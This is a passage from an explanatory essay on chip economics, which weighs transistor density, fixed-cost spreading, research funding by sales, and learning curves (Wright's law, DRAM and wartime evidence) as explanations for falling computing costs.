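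TSMC's gross margin rose from 56% in 2024 to 60% in 2025, and the whole increase came from spreading depreciation over more revenue. Revenue grew by 32%, while depreciation grew by less than 4%, from NT$616 billion (49% of production costs) to NT$638 billion (42%). Depreciation therefore fell from 21.3% of revenue to 16.8%. All other production costs together rose slightly, from 22.6% of revenue to 23.4%.

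More revenue doesn't necessarily mean more wafers. TSMC also earns more when it raises prices or when customers switch to more expensive nodes, and sales of 3nm wafers grew by 73% that year. The accounts don't separate these effects, but fuller fabs were probably part of the reason. Chen and Chen report in *TSMC 3Q25 earnings hit a record high with gross margin near 60%* that TSMC ran its 5nm and 3nm lines at full capacity in the third quarter of 2025. The pattern seems to have continued in 2026, when TSMC expected depreciation to rise by a high-teens percentage and, by July, expected revenue to grow by slightly more than 40% (MarketBeat, 2026).

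A new fab initially raises the cost of each chip, because depreciation begins as soon as the equipment is ready, when the fab is still producing few wafers. TSMC's gross margin reached 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, partly because it used more of its capacity. TSMC warned that the rapid start of 2nm production would take 3 to 4 percentage points off the margin in the second half of the year. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) reports that the margin fell in the third quarter as 2nm shipments increased.

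TSMC has to commit to a fab long before it knows whether customers will fill it. Wei says it takes more than five years to develop a technology, build the capacity and reach high-volume production. He told analysts that customers' forecasts are honest but aggressive, and that added together they are "not a truth". TSMC therefore checks the progress of AI data center construction so that its chips don't end up in storage.

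### Chips from fabs that have already paid for themselves

After five years the owner has written off the full cost of the $7 billion fab and no longer has to count $2,300 per wafer for it. The fab can usually keep running after that. *Too cheap to matter* (Friday, Roussilhe and colleagues, 2026) looks at the chips that such fabs make for toys, toothbrushes, disposable vapes and digital pregnancy tests. These chips account for most of the more than 400 billion that the industry sells each year. Most cost less than a dollar, and the cheapest microcontrollers, which are complete small computers on a chip, cost about ten cents in bulk and run at 24 MHz.

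Friday and colleagues attribute the low prices to the age of the fabs, which need little or no further investment. Manufacturers spent billions of dollars developing each old node and keep using it for as long as they can. The 350nm node dates from 1995 and is still in production, although it uses about 100 times as much silicon and power as newer technology. According to its accounts, TSMC earned NT$108 billion in 2025, about 3% of its wafer revenue, from nodes of 150nm and older, which it first offered around 2000 or earlier.

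Old fabs stay open where demand for their chips is steady enough to cover running costs, but others close. In the 2000s, when Flamm consulted for SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers, its planners assumed that an owner would upgrade a fab to a newer node at most twice and then close it as uneconomic.

These chips are cheap partly because the fabs are old, but also because the chips are tiny, averaging about 2 mm². A 300mm wafer has room for roughly 34,000 chips of that size, so even a $30,000 wafer at 2nm would cost only about 90 cents per chip. The $2,300 of depreciation in the earlier example comes to seven cents per chip, which would take most of the revenue from a chip that sells for ten cents, though a maker of 90-cent chips could absorb it.

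A paid-off fab can therefore make a profit selling chips at prices too low for a new fab to do so. But its machines limit how many chips it can make, and a company that wants to expand production has to buy new equipment. This may be why TSMC is selective about adding capacity at older nodes. It is building fabs for image sensors in Japan and for car chips in Germany, but sees little demand for more ordinary products.

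### What happens when the fab is full

The average-cost formula treats the fab as a fixed cost, which is true only until the fab is full. Suppose a company runs its $7 billion fab at its full capacity of 50,000 wafers a month. To make 100,000, it has to build a second fab. The two together cost $14 billion and process six million wafers over five years, so doubling sales leaves the fab cost per wafer unchanged at about $2,300.

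If each fab costs C and can process K wafers before its owner has written it off, a company with m fabs pays mC and can process up to mK wafers. The fab cost per wafer can't fall below C ÷ K, however many fabs the company fills, and it can rise for a while when the company adds a fab. If demand grows by only 10%, from 50,000 to 55,000 wafers a month, the company needs a second fab that stands mostly empty, and the fab cost per wafer jumps to about $4,200.

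This jump is much smaller for a company with many fabs. If a company with twenty full fabs builds another and fills a tenth of it, its fab cost per wafer rises by only 4.5%. So growth hardly changes a large manufacturer's fab cost per wafer, as long as new fabs cost the same as old ones.

TSMC is in this position at 3nm. It normally adds no capacity to a node once output reaches the planned level. But according to *台积电法说会*, the transcript of the October 2026 earnings call published by 张, demand has led it to plan four more 3nm fabs: two in Tainan, one in Arizona and one in Japan. TSMC has nearly twenty factories under construction in all. It is also getting more wafers from existing fabs and converting 5nm machines to 3nm, which is cheaper than building new fabs but can add only limited capacity.

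The new fabs may even cost more per wafer. TSMC expects starting up its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by close to 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points over the next several years. It hopes to recover some of this as its operations in Arizona grow, so a larger site probably brings some savings even after its first fab is full, though TSMC doesn't say how much.

The limit on fab capacity also narrows what Bell and Gray's explanation can cover. If fab price and transistor density both double with each generation, and the new fab processes the same area of silicon as the old one, the fab cost per transistor stays the same. Selling more chips from more identical fabs doesn't change this. For the cost to fall, each fab has to process more silicon, as it did when manufacturers moved to larger wafers, or designers have to fit more transistors into the same space.

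Process research, chip design and, up to a point, masks keep getting cheaper per unit as sales grow. If a node costs $10 billion to develop and fills one fab making 50,000 wafers a month for five years, development adds about $3,300 to the cost of each wafer. With four such fabs it adds about $830, and with eight about $420. Companies therefore have a strong reason to sell each new node widely, and smaller foundries have found it hard to keep up.

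The largest companies have already made most of this saving. TSMC spent 6.5% of its revenue on research and development in 2025, down from 7.1% the year before. If it doubled its revenue without spending more on research, it would save about 3% of revenue, but its research budget is also growing.

Nvidia is in a similar position with chip design. Even if the B200 and related chips had cost as much to design as IBS's 2nm chip, the design cost would be only $145 per chip after five million sales, compared with a production cost of about $6,400. Selling another five million would save about $73 per chip, or 1%. Nvidia's real fixed costs are higher, because it also pays for software, networking equipment and work on later chips. But they would have to be more than twenty times the design cost assumed here before doubling sales cut the unit cost by a fifth.

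By contrast, if a start-up spends $280 million on a 5nm design and sells 50,000 chips, the design adds $5,600 to the cost of each one. Doubling its sales would halve that to $2,800. Spreading fixed costs can explain why a mass-market chip is so much cheaper than a specialised one of similar complexity, and why a new product gets cheaper to supply as its sales take off. But it can't explain costs falling by 30% or 40% every year in an industry that already fills many fabs, unless growth lowers costs in some other way, such as by giving manufacturers more practice.

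A fall in orders would have a larger effect than growth. If orders fell by 30% at a company whose fabs were all full, it would still have to write off the cost of all of them, and the fab cost of each remaining wafer would rise by 43%. For the $28 billion fab, it would rise from $9,300 to $13,300.

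## Does demand also pay for the denser chips?

Spreading fixed costs over more chips makes each one cheaper without changing the chip itself. But sales also fund the development of the next process node. If manufacturers could afford to keep doubling transistor density only because their market kept growing, then the density and volume explanations describe two stages of one process, in which sales fund denser chips and denser chips lower the cost of computation.

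The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described this process in 1992. They used the term "general purpose technology" for a product that is useful in many parts of the economy and keeps improving for decades. At first it is expensive, and only a few customers with a pressing need buy it. Their purchases finance improvements, the better product attracts new kinds of buyers, and those buyers finance the next round. For most products, this cycle soon ends because there are no more improvements to make or no new buyers to attract.

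Thompson and Spanuth (2018) apply this cycle to processors in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*. Processors were first sold to a few military and scientific users, and the market later grew to more than two billion PCs. Intel alone spent $183 billion on research and new fabs between 2008 and 2017. Chipmakers can pay for a node with past profits or with money from investors who expect its chips to sell.

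Sales and density rose together for decades, as the cycle predicts, but that doesn't show which drove the other. The industry's early history is more informative because one customer bought almost all of its output.

### The first buyers of integrated circuits

An integrated circuit puts several transistors on one piece of silicon. The first ones replaced only a few components and sold for many times the price of the separate parts, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. Military and space agencies bought them anyway because they were small and light and used little power. The guidance computers for the Apollo moon program used 200,000 circuits at $20–30 each, or $4–6 million in total. By 1965 the Minuteman II missile program was an even larger buyer.

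History of Computer Communications reproduces figures for shipments to the US government. The last column subtracts them from the total.

| Year | Total shipments ($ million) | To the US government ($ million) | Government share | To everyone else ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 1 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 6 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 22 |
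| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 70 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 130 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 197 |

The government's purchases grew every year, but other buyers' purchases grew faster because prices had dropped far enough to attract them. Electronics World's *integrated circuit industry* (1965) reports that many circuits cost more than $100 at first. By late 1965, an industrial customer could buy a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, for a dollar. The magazine puts the military share of 1964 sales at only about 65%, perhaps because it didn't count NASA as military.

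Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, argues that military orders gave manufacturers the practice they needed to bring costs down, and so created the commercial market. Expected orders may also have encouraged the invention of the integrated circuit. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built one in 1958 with little military research money, but his employer hoped to sell to the military. Mowery compares the prospect of large contracts to a prize that led Texas Instruments to spend its own money on research before anyone had bought a chip.

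Direct research funding seems to have mattered less than purchases. In 1959 young companies such as Texas Instruments and Fairchild received 22% of federal research contracts for semiconductors, but they made 63% of the industry's sales.

Mowery also cites a comparison with Europe, where engineers faced the same physics. European governments spent much less, and Britain was cutting back its missile and space programs in the late 1950s while the United States expanded its own. European research contracts also had little connection to products anyone planned to sell. The comparison supports the idea that demand mattered, but it can't isolate the effect of purchases because Europe and the United States also differed in research funding.

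### Eighteen times as much research

After the 1960s, keeping up the pace of Moore's law took more and more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measure how much more with a simple equation:

> growth rate of density = research effort × research productivity

They take the growth rate as a steady 35% a year since 1971, a logarithmic rate that corresponds to doubling every two years. To measure effort, they add up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip equipment, then divide the total by the average income of male American graduates to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

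Bloom and colleagues find that research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the growth rate of density did not rise, research productivity must have fallen 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. Their estimates range from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how much of each company's research they count. Intel's own effort rose about 350-fold, but Intel was a start-up in 1971 and accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research.

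Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* replies that the rise in the number of researchers is no surprise, because chips had become about 32 million times as dense, which made the next doubling a far larger step than the first. That is a fair objection to treating the result as a puzzle, but the industry still had to pay for the additional research.

We can roughly estimate how density would have grown if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level. Density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while research productivity fell 18-fold, so productivity fell by about 13% per doubling. If productivity depends only on how dense chips already are, each doubling would have taken 14% longer than the one before. By 2014 density would have doubled only about ten times, and the next doubling would have taken about eight years.

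On this estimate, about half of the doublings depended on growth in research spending. The share is slightly smaller if researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Bloom and colleagues adjust for duplication as a check, and with that adjustment density would still have doubled about eleven times without any growth in research effort.

Most of the money probably came from chip sales, though the estimate doesn't show this. The figures cover companies' own research budgets, and a company can keep increasing its budget for decades only if its revenue grows too.

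### When costs grow faster than the market

Chip revenue did not grow fast enough for every manufacturer to keep paying for leading-edge fabs. Thompson and Spanuth report that the cost of building a leading fab rose by 11% a year over 25 years. With the cost of developing the process included, the increase was 13% a year between 2001 and 2014. The chip market grew by only 5% a year between 1996 and 2016. If costs rise by 13% a year and sales by 5%, the ratio of fixed costs to sales rises by nearly 8% a year and doubles in less than ten years.

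Most manufacturers dropped out, and the number of companies with a leading-edge fab fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four in 2014–2016 (Intel, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries). If the companies had divided the market equally, each one's share would have risen from 4% to 25%, or by about 14% a year. With the market growing 5% a year, each survivor's sales would have grown almost 20% a year, comfortably more than the 13% annual growth in costs.

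Consolidation therefore let the surviving companies pay for new nodes that the original 25 could not all have afforded. Foundries helped, because they could fill one fab with the designs of many companies. GlobalFoundries was AMD's manufacturing arm until 2009. But once four equal companies remain, one of them can at most quadruple its sales by taking the others' customers, so consolidation can't fill the gap indefinitely.

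GlobalFoundries dropped out in 2018, when it abandoned its 7nm node. A likely reason is that it expected to sell too few 7nm wafers to recover the cost of the node, even if its transistors got cheaper. The Next Platform suggests that it was worried about the rising cost of a transistor, but this seems less likely because as recently as 2017 the company had said that its own cost per transistor was still falling.

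Intel already dominated its market, so it had little share left to gain. Thompson and Spanuth estimate its ratio of fixed to variable costs by dividing its spending on research, fabs and equipment by its cost of goods sold. The ratio rose from 60% to over 100% in a decade. This measure is rough, because the cost of goods sold normally includes depreciation on existing fabs, which is a fixed cost. Even so, the cost of preparing for future chips was clearly growing faster than the cost of making current ones.

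In 2016 Intel switched from introducing a new node every two years to every three. It also began depreciating equipment over five years instead of four. Thompson and Spanuth interpret the slower schedule as a way to control costs, because Intel can spread a node's fixed cost over more chips if it uses the node for longer. If Intel spends $20 billion a year and introduces a node every three years, each node costs $60 billion. At that cost per node, introducing one every 18 months, Intel's fastest past pace, would cost $40 billion a year.

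Engineering problems would also have slowed the schedule. A company that delays a node to save money can choose a date and keep to it, so the two-year delay to Intel's 10nm processors seems more likely to have come from technical difficulty than from an effort to save money.

### When a specialised chip pays

The cycle can also run in reverse. If processors improve more slowly, customers replace them less often, and manufacturers have less money for the next improvement. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that people were keeping PCs for five to six years instead of four. American smartphone owners kept their phones for 23 months before upgrading in 2014 and 31 months in 2018.

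Some customers may switch entirely from general-purpose CPUs to specialised chips, which do fewer kinds of work but do them much faster. Fewer people buy a specialised chip, so each one carries more of the design cost. While CPUs were improving quickly, buyers could also expect them to catch up with a specialised chip before long.

Thompson and Spanuth model this choice by asking which option delivers more computation for the same money. They assume that a CPU costs $100, half of it a share of fixed costs, and that buyers replace it every four years. A specialised chip costs $50 to make plus its share of a $30 million design on an older node. If N is the number of specialised chips, its cost equals that of a series of CPUs lasting T years:

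> T = 2 × (1 + $30 million ÷ ($50 × N))

The specialised chip keeps the same speed for all T years, while the CPUs that the buyer could have had instead improve by a fraction g each year. The specialised chip breaks even if its initial speed advantage equals the average speed of those CPUs, relative to the first one:

> break-even speed-up = ((1 + g)ᵀ − 1) ÷ (T × ln(1 + g))

For example, if a company makes 167,000 specialised chips, each costs $230, of which $180 is design cost. The same money buys 2.3 CPUs, which last about nine years if used one after another. If CPUs improve by 48% a year, their average speed over that time is about ten times that of the first one. The specialised chip therefore has to be about ten times as fast as the first CPU to break even.

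The table gives the number of specialised chips needed to break even when CPUs improve by 48% a year, as in 2000–2004, and by 8% a year, as in 2008–2013. Both rates come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Speed-up from specialising | Chips needed if CPUs improve 48% a year | Chips needed if CPUs improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
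| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |

These numbers grow in proportion to the design cost. Thompson and Spanuth put the fixed cost of a specialised chip on the newest technology of 2018 at $80 million, which raises the two thresholds for a tenfold speed-up to about 445,000 and 72,000 chips. Rewriting software adds about $1 million to the fixed cost for a program of 100,000 lines, and makes customers less likely to switch back if CPUs start improving quickly again.

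The exact thresholds deserve little weight. In a run of only 27,000, each chip would cost about $1,160, as much as 46 years of successive CPUs, and nobody will use a chip for that long. A buyer whose work can easily be split across chips could instead spend the $1,160 on eleven or twelve CPUs at once. If that buyer replaces either kind of chip after four years, a tenfold speed-up breaks even at about 32,000 chips, however fast CPUs improve. AI work splits easily, so the slowdown in CPU improvement probably mattered less for AI than the size of the speed-up and the number of chips buyers wanted.

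The 8% is also disputed. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel estimate that processor prices fell by about 42% a year between 2009 and 2013, which would mean that the fall in CPU prices hadn't slowed at all.

Buyers who switch from CPUs to AI chips still help to pay for new nodes, because TSMC can make phone processors and AI chips with the same process and often the same machines, even though their designs are very different. More of the buyers' money does go to TSMC, and less to Intel. Thompson and Spanuth had instead expected specialisation to reduce funding for leading-edge nodes, partly because specialised chips often use older ones.

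### One manufacturer by 2026?

Thompson and Spanuth projected in 2018 that at some point between 2026 and 2032 the chip market would support only one leading-edge manufacturer, and they kept the projection in the published version of 2021. The date would be 2026 if the market stopped growing and 2032 if it kept growing by 5% a year. A short calculation gives the same dates if the market could support three manufacturers in 2017 and costs rise by 13% a year. The number it can support then falls to one after nine years if the market doesn't grow, or after fifteen years if it grows by 5% a year.

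They also projected that by then, building one new fab for each node would cost as much per year as the industry earns. This is hard to derive from their figures. They estimated that a fab and the preparation of a new node together cost about $14 billion, or $7 billion a year when spread over two years. If that cost grew by 13% a year, it would not reach their estimate of leading-edge revenue, about $100 billion, until around 2039, even if revenue never grew.

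More than one manufacturer remained in late 2026. TSMC was expanding 2nm production, Samsung was also making 2nm chips, and Intel was making chips with its comparable 18A process. Intel's 2012 prediction that only these three companies would remain has been more accurate.

Intel's position is weaker than the count suggests. On 18 November its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced the first outside customer for its 18A process, a milestone Intel had sought for years, according to *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026). The customer will use an improved version, 18A-P, which entered trial production in June. *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?* (박, 2026) notes that Intel hasn't disclosed the customer's name, the number of chips or when mass production will start, so outsiders can't tell how much revenue the deal will bring.

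Eight large chip buyers are considering Intel's next node, 14A, according to TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm are all reportedly* (2026). Demand for Intel's existing capacity has also recovered. Intel cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity (James, *Intel's fab roadmap examined*, 2026).

The projection's assumption about costs was roughly right. Bajarin's figures imply that fab equipment became 12–13% more expensive each year between 5nm and 2nm. The assumption about revenue was far too low, at least for the market leader. TSMC's revenue grew by 32% in 2025, to roughly $120 billion, and was on course to grow even faster in 2026. If a 2nm fab costs $28 billion and developing the node costs another $10 billion, the total is $19 billion a year over two years, or about 16% of TSMC's 2025 revenue.

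Some of that revenue growth came from higher prices instead of more chips. Higher prices and larger orders both bring in money for the next node, so financing it depends on sales in dollars, whereas spreading fixed costs depends on the number of chips.

Governments could also keep more manufacturers in business. Soft Machines' *Economics after Moore's Law* asks whether ambitious countries will want their own leading-edge fabs "even in the teeth of pure economic logic". The grants TSMC receives suggest some governments are willing to pay part of the cost.

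Thompson and Spanuth used their projection, which they did not expect to come true exactly, to argue that costs could not keep growing faster than the market and that manufacturers would have to slow down dramatically within about ten years. Many of the experts they interviewed doubted that going beyond 7nm would be worthwhile. TSMC has since introduced 5nm, 3nm and 2nm. Moving two generations, from 5nm to 2nm, took roughly five years, which is a little slower than the old pace of two years per generation but not a dramatic slowdown.

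### Do physics and ideas set the pace instead?

A supporter of the density explanation can accept that research costs money but deny that money determines when a new node arrives. On this view, engineers have to solve a series of physical problems, and a larger budget can't speed them up much.

The best evidence for this view comes from around 2005, when chips could no longer run faster without overheating. Processor performance on a standard set of programs had grown by 52% a year for two decades, but growth then slowed to 22% a year. PC sales still grew by an average of 9% a year between 2000 and 2010, so demand hadn't collapsed. Manufacturers had the money to keep increasing density, but they couldn't use it to keep raising clock speeds. Thompson and Spanuth themselves call physical limits perhaps the most important outside cause of the slowdown.

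Intel's later delay supports the same view. In 2017 it spent $25 billion, almost 40% of its revenue, on research, fabs and equipment, but its 10nm processors were still two years late.

The transistor also came before its market. Mowery traces it to a program of basic research that Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, began in the 1930s. Chip sales could not have paid for that research, but AT&T did have a future need in mind. It expected its growing network to require huge numbers of relays and wanted something better.

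Physics can't be the whole explanation either, because new nodes began to arrive faster after American companies drew up their shared roadmap. If nodes had already been arriving as fast as physics allowed, better coordination could not have sped them up. The National Research Council's *Deconstructing the Computer* (2005) describes how 250–300 engineers met in Dallas in 1991 to start the roadmap. Collecting the data for it cost about $1 million a year, a tiny fraction of the price of a fab.

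The competition between Intel and TSMC also suggests that demand matters. Both companies faced the same physical constraints, and Intel was ahead in 2012. Intel depended on PCs, while TSMC made chips for smartphones, which outsold PCs five to one in 2017. TSMC then took the lead. Its growing market is a plausible reason, but better engineering decisions could also explain it.

Sales limit how much the industry can spend on research, and physics probably determines how much progress that spending buys. The 18-fold rise in research effort fits this explanation, since each doubling of density became harder and the industry kept going by spending more. If so, forecasters can't treat density as independent of demand over several decades. They nearly can over a few years, because TSMC needs more than five years to take a new technology from development to high-volume production, so it must have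 begun work on 2nm by about 2020, well before the AI boom.

Money from the boom could not begin to affect new nodes until around the end of the 2020s. If revenue is the main constraint, nodes should then arrive sooner or bring larger gains in density than they have recently. If physics is the main constraint, the extra money will mostly pay for more fabs of the kind TSMC already knows how to build.

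## Do the data show that volume itself lowers cost?

Besides spreading fixed costs and paying for research, higher sales may lower the cost of a chip by giving manufacturers more practice. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who later ran American aircraft production during the Second World War, proposed a formula for this kind of learning:

> cost = a × Q^(−b)

Here Q is cumulative production (every unit made so far), a is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how fast the cost falls. Each time Q doubles, the cost is multiplied by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the fraction saved with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). Wright found a learning rate of about 20% for airplanes, so b is about 0.32. At that rate the 100th airplane costs 23% as much as the first, and the 200th costs 18%.

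### Why two different laws fit the same data

A general version of Moore's law makes a rival prediction, that the cost of a product falls by the same percentage every year however much of it anyone makes. In 1979 Sahal showed that the two laws can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, so that Q = Q₀e^(gt) after t years. Putting this into Wright's law gives:

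> cost = a × (Q₀e^(gt))^(−b) = (a × Q₀^(−b)) × e^(−bgt)

The part in brackets is constant, so the cost falls exponentially at the rate b × g, as the general version of Moore's law predicts. As long as production grows steadily, more years of data won't help decide between the laws.

By the same algebra, Wright's law with a learning rate of 20% implies that a 30% fall in cost takes 1.6 doublings of cumulative output. Cumulative output would therefore have to about triple every year for cost to fall by 30% a year. It would have to grow almost sevenfold every year for cost to fall by 46% a year, as the cost of computing did between 1995 and 2006.

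Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these laws on 62 technologies, including beer, aluminum, transistors and DRAM (the main memory chip in computers). Each series covers 10 to 39 years. They fitted each law to the data available up to a given year, then compared its forecasts with what later happened. They repeated this for different starting years and forecasting periods.

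Wright's law made the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind, and the difference was of borderline statistical significance. The choice of technology affected the forecast errors about ten times as much as the choice of law. A third formula, in which cost depends on annual instead of cumulative production, did worse over short periods. Nagy and colleagues take this as a sign that manufacturers both learn from past production and benefit from current scale.

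Sahal's result predicts this near tie, because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. Nagy and colleagues also checked it directly by dividing the rate at which each technology's cost fell by the rate at which its cumulative production grew. The quotient closely matched the b they got by fitting Wright's law.

Wright's law also had an advantage in this test because its forecasts used actual future production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. A technology whose production suddenly sped up or slowed down would provide a better test. If solar panel production began to grow faster, costs would fall faster too under Wright's law, while under Moore's law they would keep falling at the same rate. The 62 technologies included too few such cases to decide between the two laws.

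### Cheaper products also sell more

Even a perfect fit to Wright's law would not prove that production lowers cost, because low prices also raise sales. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, criticised energy and climate models for relying on learning curves that ignore this problem. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, set out his argument as a small model. Cost falls partly through learning, with a true value of b, and partly at a steady rate h for reasons unrelated to the product's own sales, such as inventions in other industries. The price equals the cost. Demand grows at a rate d when the price stays the same, and each 1% cut in price raises sales by a further ε%. Someone who fits Wright's law to the resulting data will find:

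> apparent b = (h + b × d) ÷ (h × ε + d)

This equals the true b if h is zero. Otherwise the apparent b is usually too high, and it can look convincing even when there is no learning.

Suppose that b is zero and that the cost of a chip falls by 30% a year entirely because of outside inventions. Suppose also that demand would grow by 10% a year at a constant price, and that each 1% price cut raises sales by 1.8%, a typical estimate for memory chips. Sales then slightly more than double every year, and the data show a learning rate of about 28%. Anyone who used that rate to predict the effect of a subsidy would expect large savings from extra production, but there would be none.

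Adding a time trend to the formula, to capture progress unrelated to production, rarely solves the problem. Cumulative production is a sum over many years, so a single good or bad year barely changes it. Its logarithm therefore rises in almost a straight line, just like the time trend, and a regression can't separate their effects. Lafond and colleagues report that Nordhaus's estimates of b often fell far outside the plausible range of 0 to 0.5, and could change more than tenfold when he added a trend. Nagy and colleagues tried a formula that combined Wright's law with Moore's law, but dropped it because it fitted past data well and forecast badly.

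### Counting transistors or counting wafers

Chips also raise the problem of what to count as a unit. If an analyst measures volume in transistors, a chipmaker that doubles its transistor density doubles its "volume" without making any more wafers. A fall in cost caused by higher density then looks like evidence that volume lowers cost.

According to Intel's figures, its cost per transistor fell to 11% of the starting level between 2002 and 2014, as density rose about 23-fold and the cost of processing each unit of silicon area rose 2.5-fold. Suppose, for illustration, that Intel's annual output of silicon grew by 5% a year and its cumulative output grew at the same rate.

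| Cost measured per | Output counted in | Growth in output, 2002–2014 | Change in cost with each doubling of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor | Transistors | 41-fold | falls 34% |
| Transistor | Silicon area | 1.8-fold | falls 93% |
| Silicon area | Silicon area | 1.8-fold | nearly triples |

None of these is a reliable learning rate. Most of the growth behind the 34% came from density, although the figure itself looks reasonable. If Intel's silicon output had not grown, its transistor output would still have risen 23-fold, and the apparent learning rate would have been 39%. The 93% comes from dividing a very large fall in cost by less than one doubling of output. It drops to 74% if silicon output grew by 10% a year instead of 5%. The last row is the closest to Wright's original idea of making the same thing repeatedly, but the 2014 wafers went through a much more complicated process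 than the 2002 wafers.

The right unit for measuring volume depends on how volume is supposed to lower cost. Engineers learn to avoid defects as they process more wafers, so wafers are a sensible unit for that kind of learning. An analyst who thinks sales lower cost by paying for denser chips should use revenue instead. Transistor counts suit neither purpose, because they rise with density, which is part of what the analyst is trying to explain.

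The best-known learning rate for chips, 28%, is also based on weak evidence. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) traces it to a 1979 study by the US Department of Commerce, which compared the average price of integrated circuits with cumulative output between 1964 and 1975. The study took its data from an investment bank's newsletter and didn't control for anything else that might have lowered prices. It also measured output in circuits, which held many more transistors in 1975 than in 1964.

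### Learning within one generation of memory chips

Irwin and Klenow largely avoided the problem of units by studying DRAM one generation at a time. Every 64K chip stores the same number of bits, so the count of 64K chips doesn't rise when a new generation stores more bits per chip. Manufacturers could still shrink a chip during its generation, so the estimates probably include some of the effect of density.

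"Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry" (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) uses quarterly prices and shipments from 32 companies between 1974 and 1992, covering seven generations of DRAM memory chips from 4K to 16M. The data didn't include costs, so the paper infers them from prices, market shares and an assumption about how strongly demand responds to price. It finds an average learning rate of 20%, meaning that cost fell 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. Estimates for individual generations range from 10% to 27%.

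The savings came mainly from higher yields. Early in a generation, as many as 90% of chips could be defective, but with experience a manufacturer could bring this below 10%. If the cost of processing a wafer stays the same, raising the yield from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of a working chip to a ninth. At a learning rate of 20%, that takes about ten doublings of cumulative output. After that, better yields can save at most another 10%, so learning of this kind can't keep lowering costs much unless a new generation restarts the process.

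When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend, the average learning rate hardly changed, at 18%, but the estimates for single generations became erratic, dropping to 1% for 1M chips and rising to 32% for 4M chips. This is the instability Nordhaus warned about, and it makes the average more trustworthy than any one estimate. An earlier study by Gruber, which Irwin and Klenow cite, found no significant learning in DRAM after including time and current output. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* also finds less learning in DRAM after accounting for companies making several products at once. Learning was fastest early in a product's life.

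For the long-run cost of computation, the most important question is whether learning carries over from one generation of chips to the next. Irwin and Klenow found a sizeable effect in only two of seven cases, from 4K to 16K chips and from 256K to 1M chips. In the other five, the effect was negligible or too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The history of the industry also supports the view that little learning carries over. Between the 16K and 64K generations, seven companies without DRAM experience entered the market, while five experienced ones left.

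Companies learned from each other within a generation of chips. A company learned about a third as much from each additional chip a competitor made as from each additional chip of its own, whether or not the competitor was in the same country. A typical company's competitors together made more than three times as many chips as it did, so most of its useful experience came from them. A company's share of production is therefore a poor predictor of how fast its costs will fall.

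Newer evidence from foundries gives a similar learning rate but differs from earlier evidence on what learning carries over. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, estimate a rate of around 22% using data from 2004 to 2019. They find that a foundry's experience with one technology substantially lowers its costs with others, and that knowledge also passes between companies in different countries. Their estimated rate is much smaller if they leave out this international learning.

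The results may disagree because foundries share more equipment and methods between nodes than DRAM makers did between generations. But Goldberg and colleagues also infer costs from prices using an economic model, so neither result is as reliable as one based on actual cost records.

### When the buyer cared about victory, not price

Wartime production offers a way around Nordhaus's objection. During the Second World War, the American government bought weapons because commanders needed them, largely regardless of whether prices had fallen. A review board at the War Department wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Orders also rose and fell with events on the battlefield, so cumulative production didn't grow smoothly enough to look like a time trend.

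Ford started producing the M-20 armored car in May 1943 and reached 400 cars a month by September. Monthly output had fallen sharply by the following spring, but the labor needed for each car kept falling. This is what Wright's law predicts, because cumulative production keeps rising even when monthly production drops. If cost depended only on current scale, labor per car would have gone back up.

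Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets: labor hours for 152 production series of aircraft, ships and vehicles, costs for 523 military products, and price indices for branches of the War Department. They estimated how much of the fall in cost came from experience with the product and how much from a time trend common to all products. The table gives their results, with estimates of b converted to learning rates.

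| Data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the fall in cost due to the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Product costs | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Experience and the time trend therefore contributed about equally overall. The learning rates drop when Lafond and colleagues add a trend, as Nordhaus argued they would, but they don't fall close to zero. This is evidence against the strong claim that learning curves could be nothing but a statistical illusion. However, the estimated rate for product costs falls by almost half, which supports Nordhaus's warning that simple learning curves exaggerate the effect of production.

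The result for labor hours is the most reliable. For contract prices, the learning effect disappears if each branch has its own time trend, although the data are too imprecise to rule out the original estimate. Lafond and colleagues also had to guess how much of each product manufacturers had made before the war. Across the guesses they consider plausible, the trend accounts for at most about 70% of the fall in cost.

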